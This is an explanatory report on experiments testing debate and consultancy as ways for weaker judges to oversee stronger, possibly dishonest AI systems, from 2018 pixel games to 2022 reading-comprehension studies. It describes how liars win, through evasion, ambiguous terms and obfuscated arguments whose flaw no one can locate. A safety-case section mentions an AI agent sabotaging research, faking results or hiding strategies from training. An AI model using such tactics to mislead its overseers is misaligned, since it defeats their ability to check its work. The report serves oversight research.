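# Empirical studies of debate and consultancy with humans and language models

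## What debate and consultancy experiments test

In AI safety research, debate involves two people or two AI models arguing against each other before a judge who knows less than they do and decides which answer is right. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single advisor argues for one answer before the same kind of judge. Researchers use both to test whether a weak overseer can get correct answers from a stronger system that may be dishonest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training AI systems through debate.

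In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a long scientific report, a rater who cannot follow the science will reward whatever looks right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warn that such ratings produce models that merely sound truthful. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback on work that raters cannot check "scalable oversight", and debate is one proposed solution.

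### The debate hypothesis

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what the human supervisor can do. On easy tasks, the supervisor can demonstrate the right behaviour. On harder tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, the supervisor cannot perform the task but can recognise success. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to reply and the second a chance to respond.

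In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In training, copies of one model play each other, as Go programs do, and are rewarded for winning. After training, users need only the opening answer.

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a debater who lies can expect an equally able opponent to expose the lie, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that has to be tested in each setting.

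A short exchange can be enough because, although the complete justification for an answer is a vast tree of claims, two strong opponents lead the judge down the one branch where they disagree. In their example, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit, and gives a subtotal for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one subtotal is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they soon arrive at a single number, which the judge can test. The judge can therefore catch a false total with some addition and one primality check.

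Complexity theory can describe precisely how debate extends the range of questions a judge can answer. In this model, the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent can supply evidence x for H to check, H can answer the questions in NP. If an opponent can then give a reply y, the condition for accepting an answer to question q becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument survives every reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and a debate of polynomial length reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. People are not polynomial-time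 algorithms, and they may cling to what they already believe.

### One question, argued twice

In 2018, researchers could not test debate on systems that think better than people, so Irving and colleagues suggested instead using debaters who know more than the judge because they can see something the judge cannot.

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Pang and colleagues gave five people 45 seconds with each question and its passage. If most of them answered wrongly but unhurried readers answered correctly, the question went into a HARD subset of 3,360 questions. New readers with unlimited time, voting in groups of three, got 93.5% of all questions right and 89.1% of the HARD ones. Debate researchers usually keep only the correct answer and the most tempting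 wrong one, and they favour the science-fiction stories, whose plots nobody can guess from general knowledge.

Suppose a pilot in a story, Ilse, turns her supply ship around a day before it reaches a mining station, and the question is why. Answer A is that she realised the station's distress call was a forgery, and answer B is that she was running out of fuel. A is correct, though an early scene shows a low fuel gauge.

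Under Michael and colleagues' rules, both debaters can read the story, and each defends a randomly assigned answer. The judge sees the question and the two answers, and first gives a probability for each, such as 50% and 50%. The debaters then write opening statements at the same time, using up to 750 characters each, of which 250 may be quotation. The software highlights genuine quotes, so the judge knows that the words come from the story, though a debater may still use them misleadingly. Here, the debater for B quotes the line about the gauge, while the debater for A quotes Ilse comparing the distress call with the station's clock.

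From then on the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities. The judge sees both new speeches at the same time, because liars often take longer to write and the delay would give them away. Debater A quotes a later scene in which Ilse taps the gauge and finds it stuck. Debater B has to explain that away and does it badly. The judge moves to 80% for A and ends the session.

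The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. After one continuation, a judge who puts 80% on the correct answer, A, scores −0.37. If B had been correct, the same judge would have scored −2.37. Judges do best under this rule by reporting their true degree of belief and stopping when another round is unlikely to help. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability on their own answer, which is −0.32 for A and −2.32 for B in this example, with no penalty for length.

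In consultancy, the judge talks to a single consultant, who defends an answer chosen by coin toss. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation, so that the judge can receive as much text per round as in a debate. Suppose the consultant is assigned B. The consultant quotes the low gauge reading and leaves out the scene where Ilse finds the gauge stuck. The judge can ask whether she ever checked the gauge, but the consultant can reply with another true but irrelevant quote, and nobody in the session gains by quoting the decisive scene.

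Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single unreliable expert advises a rater who cannot check its claims. A coin toss decides whether the consultant defends the right or the wrong answer, so the judge starts with even odds in both consultancy and debate. A real model would probably defend the right answer more than half the time, and researchers dispute whether the coin toss makes consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

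Details vary between experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and had both debaters write simultaneously in each. Debaters had 150 words per speech and consultants had 300. They ran each consultancy twice, with the consultant arguing once for each answer. In most of the debates, the judge read the speeches but did not take part.

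### What the judge lacks

Hiding a story from the judge creates an information gap. Debate's accuracy can then be compared with that of an unaided judge, who answers from the question alone, and that of a judge who reads the story. In the model experiments of Khan and colleagues, these two baselines were 48% and 92.5%. The design is a form of "sandwiching", in which a non-expert tries to reach the level of experts with help from a system, on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Nobody can yet grade the superhuman case directly, and the UK AI Security Institute calls sandwiching tests only approximate.

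An information gap is a weak stand-in for superhuman ability because the debaters may help merely by showing the judge the right paragraph. That provides little evidence about whether judges can follow reasoning beyond their own. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore added tasks with a capability gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In these tasks, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at solving the problem.

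The size of such a gap depends on the pairing of debater and judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro debated puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 before a weaker judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Working alone, the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge solved 12.5%. The gap was much narrower in one of the paper's programming pairings, at 73.7% and 65.2%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies before lay people and weaker models, and used general benchmark rankings as evidence of a gap between the models. When nothing is hidden from the judge, there is no source-reading judge to serve as a ceiling. The unaided judge is also a much tougher comparison, because a judge who can see the whole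 problem may do well without help.

Experiments also differ in who picks the positions. In the original proposal, both agents may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign sides. Irving and colleagues recommended this for trials with people, because people might otherwise all choose to be honest, which would leave the hypothesis untested. Kenton and colleagues also studied formats in which one agent chooses its position. In open consultancy, the advisor argues for the answer it would give. In open debate, one debater does the same and an opponent argues the other side. Elasky and colleagues gave the second agent a choice as well, with a proposer who offers a solution and a critic who may agree with it.

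A judge's accuracy means something different depending on whether the consultant chooses which answer to defend or is assigned one. In the hidden-article tasks of Kenton and colleagues, consultants who chose picked the correct answer 88% of the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 88% in open consultancy and 50% in the assigned version, despite judging the same way in both. For oversight, the most informative measure is how often the judge rejects the consultant's answer when the consultant has chosen wrongly.

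### Accuracy, persuasiveness and calibration

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final decision is correct. For assigned consultancy, researchers average accuracy over sessions where the advisor is right and sessions where the advisor is wrong.

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend, so Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters swap sides and average the results. When many debaters meet different opponents, an Elo rating, borrowed from chess, puts them on one scale. For debaters 1 and 2 with ratings E₁ and E₂,

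win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 100-point rating lead means winning 64% of the time. Researchers can also rate one model twice, once for debates in which it defends correct answers and once for debates in which it defends wrong ones. If those ratings are 1,100 and 1,000, the formula predicts that the judge will choose correctly 64% of the time when the model debates a copy of itself. The prediction is the same for a far more persuasive model rated 1,300 and 1,200. More persuasive debaters therefore improve accuracy only if the advantage of defending the correct answer also grows. Measuring that advantage requires an answer key, but the overall rating can be used even where nobody knows the truth.

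A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Calibration matters because an overseer who knows when they are unsure can at least withhold a verdict. Michael and colleagues sort judgments into confidence bands ten percentage points wide, compare stated confidence with accuracy in each band, and average the differences into an "expected calibration error". If a judge is about 95% sure of 20 verdicts and gets 16 right, the error for that band is 15 points.

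### Deciding, training and discussing

Someone may want debate only to make a better decision today, in which case accuracy is all that matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy, and that a second model could supply objections.

The 2018 proposal had a different purpose, which was to use the verdict as a reward for training the model. A judge's errors then affect more than a single question. Random mistakes tend to average out over training, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent one. Elasky and colleagues add that wrongly accepting an answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward. Most experiments don't train a model. They test judges on debates between existing models, which Kenton and colleagues describe as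 a proxy for how useful debate would be in training. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the studies so far had made supervisors more accurate, but that the goal was to make the trained models more accurate. Some later work, including *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), does use debate to produce the reward.

The word "debate" also refers to a technique in which models discuss a question to reach a better answer as a group, rather than to convince a weaker judge who oversees them. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023), several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds until they converged. The technique has a mixed record of improving answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised their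 work alone matched or beat models that discussed it, on a hard set of general-knowledge questions. These results bear little on oversight and are outside the scope of this report.

### What a safety argument needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it works.

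The argument has four steps. Training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain by playing differently. At that equilibrium the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use. And in this setting, errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster. Several premises sit underneath:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | What experiments can add |
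|---|---|---|
| Training finds the best strategies for both debaters | A proof that efficient strategies exist; training gains that level off | They can show that progress has stopped, but a better strategy may still exist |
| The model does not hide winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them ("exploration hacking") | No reliable method yet | Tests on models that researchers have deliberately taught to hold back |
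| False arguments that nobody can refute do not win | A proof about the debate protocol | Trials can show whether such arguments turn up in practice |
| Small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not flip the conclusion ("stability") | Buhl and colleagues leave this blank | Trials could measure how often it holds for real questions |
| Judges make few systematic errors, and models that stand in for them copy them faithfully | Trial debates; tests of the stand-in models for deception | A direct test, where the right answer is known |
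| The setting tolerates occasional errors | Analysis of how many bad actions real damage would take | Little |

Since 2025, the most progress has been on the premise about irrefutable arguments. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can find the false one, even if both know that one is false. This cannot happen in the prime-counting game, because Bob always knows which half to challenge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to address this problem. One debater breaks the question into subclaims, the other assigns each a probability, and the first must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If neither can find the flaw, the second debater can assign low probabilities to all the subclaims and win on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove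 that this strategy works with an amount of computation comparable to the opponent's. Some correct but delicate arguments also lose under these rules, so a failure of stability makes the method less useful but not less safe. The first version of the paper contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

No theorem can establish the premise about judges. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), it requires the procedure to cope both with noise in human answers, which more sampling can reduce, and with consistent human errors, which more sampling does not remove. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. Debate and consultancy experiments mostly address this premise and the underlying hypothesis that truth has the advantage. Elasky and colleagues say they test only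 a narrow prerequisite, whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal of correctness than the alternatives do.

Buhl and colleagues themselves judged in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for justifying a system after it has been built, whereas safety-critical industries track hazards throughout a system's life. Experiments are also limited because researchers need questions with known answers to score judges, and judges who do well on those may do worse on the questions that require debate.

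## Pixel games and the first debates between people, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, language models could not yet sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues first tried debate with pictures. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed.

The judge is an image classifier. Irving and colleagues trained one version to identify a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and another to do so from four. On random pixels, the six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for blind guessing. The researchers then froze both judges, because training a judge during the debates would have required the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

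The debaters choose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs. Before each move, the program tries 10,000 continuations, runs the judge on the result of each, and makes the move it has explored most. Because the search uses the actual judge and the actual test image, it comes close to perfect play.

Suppose the image shows a 5. The honest debater claims 5 and the liar claims 6. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge has seen six pixels. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the liar reveals pixels in the curve at the bottom, which a 5 and a 6 share, and the honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank. The judge scores only the two claimed digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

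In this version the liar must commit to a false digit before the first pixel appears. The researchers played one game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and the liar won the image if any of the nine succeeded. They also tried a version without commitment, in which the judge chooses among all ten digits and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The table gives the honest debater's win rate.

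| Pixels | Who moves first | Liar does not commit | Liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Moving second helps, since the second player can respond to what the first has shown, but whether the liar must commit to a digit matters far more. A liar who has not committed can steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit turns out to be closest. Much of the usually quoted gain from debate, from 59.4% to 88.9% accuracy, therefore comes from the commitment rule. Without that rule, the judge has the same ten-way choice as in the baseline, and debate adds 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

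The pixel game is an easy case for debate because the debaters cannot make up pixels the way people arguing in words can make up facts. The liar can only select true pixels that mislead, and Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that support the truth than pixels that support any particular lie. The classifier judging the game is also already trained to recognize digits, so it can interpret every pixel it gets, whereas a person judging an unfamiliar subject may not know what a true statement implies.

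Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Liars could easily pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater could not show the black gap that would have ruled out an 8.

### Cats, dogs and human liars

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version with words. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge cannot see it. The debaters can say whatever they like and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game, and only that pixel is guaranteed to be true.

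Revealing one pixel can settle a disagreement about a larger part of an image. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to lie again, and eventually he makes a false claim about a particular pixel. Alice then reveals that pixel. Bob could also reveal a pixel if Alice misstated its colour, so if he doesn't, he in effect concedes that she told the truth. The method stops working when the two agree about every colour but disagree about what the colours mean, for instance whether a dark patch is a nostril or a shadow.

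OpenAI staff never ran a formal trial of the game, but when they played it informally, the honest debater usually won, partly because people find it hard to lie quickly. A judge could give each player 15 seconds to list details of the photograph, and the liar would struggle to invent a consistent picture in time. An AI system might not have this difficulty. The OpenAI players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information.

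In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued for a research programme in which people replace the AI debaters. Debate depends on whether human judges can recognise the honest side, and researchers could study this without waiting for better language models. What they learned about people would still apply as AI systems changed.

Irving and Askell thought debate might amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. Judges who drop a bias once somebody points it out would reach better verdicts than they could alone, but those who enjoy hearing their bias confirmed would reach worse ones, because debaters would learn to feed it. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

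Irving and Askell also saw how a human trial could mislead. The aim is to learn whether honesty wins when both sides play as well as possible, but people may be poor liars, out of inclination or lack of practice. An honest win against a poor liar is little evidence that honesty would win against a trained AI debater. They worried most about experiments that would make a method look sound when it does not work.

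Their own informal debates between computer scientists showed how much the format matters. One was about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. (BPP is roughly P with coin flips and a small chance of error allowed.) The lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake.

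In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge interrupt. The liar claimed that a quantum computer can quickly solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logic circuit's inputs makes it output "true". The honest debater demanded to know the exact operation the supposed algorithm performs, then showed that the resulting probabilities did not add up to one. Every judge, including several who read only the transcript, identified the liar. Irving and Askell offered the debate as an illustration, not as data.

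### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the larger effort that followed at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The team first planned a conventional experiment in which debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would judge the transcripts. The researchers would compare the verdicts with two baselines, the judges' accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline closely resembles what researchers later called consultancy.

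The team gave up the plan. The workers rushed, and the results were still unreliable after the team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Measuring small differences from a baseline seemed premature. The team wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, so it aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

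The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a firm grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. The team had also tried debates about a text that only the debaters could read, the design that most later researchers adopted. The team preferred physics because the judge has to cope with unfamiliar ideas as well as missing facts.

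A good question also needed an answer that the debaters could explain. The team had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies because none of its debaters or experimenters could find a compelling explanation for the slinkies' behaviour, even though video shows it clearly.

The debaters were contractors and team members who knew more physics than the judges. One debater defended the right answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. The team later screened its judges, accepting people who answered all five questions correctly on a critical-reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the liar against trained honest debaters. The team offered the honest debaters $30 an hour.

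This was iterative protocol design, not a controlled trial. The team ran debates, mostly with insiders, looked for whatever had beaten the honest side, changed the rules to prevent it and ran more. Barnes told Filan (2021), host of a podcast on AI safety research, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work. Research of this kind can find weaknesses, since one debate in which a liar beats a competent opponent in front of an attentive judge is enough to prove that the rules have a flaw. But the write-ups give no overall accuracy, and because the rules, questions and judges all changed, we cannot tell how much any one repair helped or whether debate beat a single advisor. Even a long run of honest wins would not have been strong evidence that the rules worked, since a better liar might have found a strategy that the team had missed.

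### Dodging and double meanings

In free-text debates, liars won by refusing to commit to a clear position. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The liar stalled by pretending not to understand "varying", then asked a different question. The judge soon lost track of which objections had been answered. A liar could also put the honest debater on the defensive by being the first to break down the problem, and doing so in a misleading way.

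Barnes and colleagues responded by imposing a structure. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, supporting their position with two to four short claims in a total of 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. The debater who made a disputed claim either concedes the objection or challenges it, and one challenged objection becomes the entire subject of the next round. The judge decides the debate mainly on its final round, when the dispute should be narrow enough to settle. Judges are told to assume that exactly one debater is honest, so their task is to catch a lie rather than weigh two cases.

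As the dispute narrowed, it depended more on ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the surrounding tub overflows. If the honest debater denied that displacement increases, the liar said that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does sink and displace more water. If the honest debater denied that the tub would overflow, the liar said that "the iceberg" had included the air. Each reply made sense alone, but no single meaning supported the whole argument. The honest debater could rarely explain this to a layperson in 250 characters.

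The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know which part of the argument is under attack. Here the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the copy says ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If the copy says both, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

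The team could not save a copy of a human debater, which is simple with a language model, so they devised substitutes. In one, debaters told each other in advance what their terms meant, and if an answer later surprised them, they replayed the debate from that point. In the complexity-theory model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples.

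By the end of 2020 the rules had grown further. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), list these problems and repairs among others:

| Problem | What went wrong | Rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading implications | A liar makes only true claims that together suggest a false answer, so there is no single claim to attack | Debaters may argue about which answer the claims support as a whole |
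| Unclear truth | Some statements are neither plainly true nor plainly false | The judge picks the better of two answers |
| Looping | A liar returns to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check | A debater pays a little of their score to choose what to discuss next |
| Overconfidence | A liar gains by overstating probabilities | Scores depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

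The payment works because debaters know better than the judge where the mistake lies. An honest debater who pays to pursue a mistake recovers the payment by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps paying without finding one.

The scoring change deals with a less obvious incentive, which is to exaggerate confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, the liar wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score like the one in later experiments, the liar gains about 0.03 points over the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false. On average, the liar scores 0.12 points lower than the honest debater.

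### A flaw nobody can find

All these repairs assume that an honest debater can find the false step in a false argument. Irving and colleagues' theorem guarantees this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Human experts may not find the step, as Barnes discovered while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes.

Barnes was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, Barnes argued from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure. The principle seemed to imply higher pressure in one of the pipes, which would send the water farther. Since the principle also ignores friction, the two conclusions contradicted each other and there had to be a mistake somewhere, but Barnes could not find it as the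 honest debater. Under the rules, an argument stands if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. The honest debater could still have offered the perpetual-motion argument, but then a layperson would have had to weigh two whole physics arguments, which the protocol was designed to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a liar could build one for every physics question they were studying. The liar picks a subclaim that is related to the false answer and has about an even chance of being true. The liar then asserts both the subclaim and that it implies the answer, and defends these two assertions by repeating these steps for each.

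Formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false claim and A a statement that neither debater can settle. The liar asserts

A, and A ⇒ F.

If A is true, then A ⇒ F is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false. Exactly one of the two is wrong, and nobody who is unsure about A knows which. To defend A, the liar picks another uncertain statement B and asserts

B ⇒ A, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.

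If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. The liar splits A ⇒ F in the same way. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ assertions, exactly one of them false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow reaches the false one less than 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge checks the last step and finds it correct.

Judges cannot distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. When Barnes and Christiano started to write out honest arguments for their physics answers, they had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument tree expanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it. A dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument contains a mistake that is impossible to locate, which is the same thing an honest debater says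 about an obfuscated argument.

Sometimes the honest side can explain why it cannot find the flaw. One example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A liar can argue that it has no prime factors by asserting that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. The honest debater can still tell the judge that finding factors is far harder than proving that they exist, so the failure to find one means little. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. But an expert in physics may have only a feeling, from working on many similar problems, that an approach is suspicious, and debate offers no good way to convey that feeling to a layperson.

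The discovery greatly lowered Barnes and Christiano's hopes for debate. They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with that power. In complexity terms, the limit drops from NEXP to MA, the class of problems in which one party writes out a complete short proof and a judge with access to random numbers checks it. A debate is hardly necessary for arguments that short, since the debaters could write out the whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check it line by line.

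Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that liars can do this. They had constructed several such arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce more. Theorists still took the problem seriously. The prover-estimator rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid it when a question splits into sufficiently stable subproblems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theory paper on a further debate protocol, describes it as a major obstacle to finding provably correct rules.

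## Short written debates that did not help readers, 2022

In 2022, researchers based mainly at New York University ran two controlled studies of whether debate made judges more accurate, which the OpenAI team had never measured. They found no benefit in either study. They took their stories and questions from QuALITY. Judges could open the whole story, but only for a short time, so the debaters' advantage was mostly that they had more time to read.

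### One argument for each answer

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. A writer read a story of about 5,000 words and argued for one assigned answer to each question about it. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets copied from the story, each up to 250 characters. The researchers did not tell the writers which answers were correct, though a careful reader could usually tell.

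Writers earned $18 per story plus a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The difference also gave writers more reason to work on misleading arguments than on sound ones.

Neither writer saw the other's argument, so the judge read two separate one-sided cases, a format that later researchers call double consultancy. This format looks the same to a judge as a debate when each writer has only one turn.

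One question was what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The writer defending the correct answer quoted a scene in a fashionable bar, where Si is taken aback when a woman recognises him. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted passages about a gold watch that Si was given at a banquet and would gladly have swapped for something more useful. All the quotations were genuine, and the judge had to decide which behaviour counted as humility.

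The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They had unlimited time to read the question and its two answers, then 90 seconds with the story and any other material in their condition. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the story, the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took the judge to the highlighted lines in the story. Workers moved between conditions over three rounds but never judged the same question twice. They earned 15 cents per question and 40 cents more for a correct answer. To catch inattentive workers, the researchers included questions with an obvious answer, for instance by attaching an argument about a different question to the wrong option.

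Three workers judged each question in each condition. The released dataset has 1,472 questions, or about 4,400 judgments per condition and 13,000 in all. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately by how they had picked the wrong answer. In the original QuALITY tests, hurried readers had mistakenly chosen some of the wrong answers, unhurried readers had judged some to be the most tempting alternative, and about half met both criteria.

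| Wrong answer | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled hurried readers and tempted unhurried ones | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Tempted unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if the 4,400 judgments per condition were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of about two points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the same workers and questions recur. So it is unclear whether the arguments did any harm, but a benefit of five or ten points would have been hard to miss.

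### Why the quotations helped

The snippets helped even though the people who chose them were trying to win and half of those people were defending a wrong answer. A judge with 90 seconds can read perhaps a fifteenth of the story, and the snippets narrow the search to a few places that two motivated readers thought important. The judge can then read the surrounding lines and form an opinion without anyone's commentary.

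The choice of baseline therefore matters. Judges who saw snippets and arguments did 1 to 5 points better than judges who saw only the story. If Parrish and colleagues had run only those two conditions, they might have reported a small success for debate. The snippets-only condition showed that the quotations were enough to explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the wider set of QuALITY experiments, in which debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage.

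Some judges may barely have read the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments, although two full-length arguments would take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Of 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

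Each extra ten words in an argument also made judges about 1.2 points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra snippet made them 4.2 points more likely. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so favoring longer arguments could not help judges find the correct answer.

### Adding counter-arguments

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because they did not respond to each other. To test this, they reused the existing arguments and hired new writers to rebut them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi, et al., 2022).

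There were ten of these writers according to the main text and twelve according to the appendix. Each saw both original arguments for a question and wrote a reply to one of them, with the option of adding snippets. They again earned $18 per story, plus a bonus that depended on the judges. Writers defending the correct answer got 20 cents for each judge who chose it, and those defending the wrong answer got 75 cents for each judge who chose it or declined to choose.

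The researchers chose the judges more carefully this time. They hired 32 people through Upwork and, after a pilot, kept the 16 who were most accurate when they could see the story. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, enough to read about a quarter of a typical story. They judged each question once with the opening material and again with the material from the second round. One condition included the arguments and counter-arguments, and the other had only the snippets. The researchers dropped the story-only condition because they had already shown that snippets helped.

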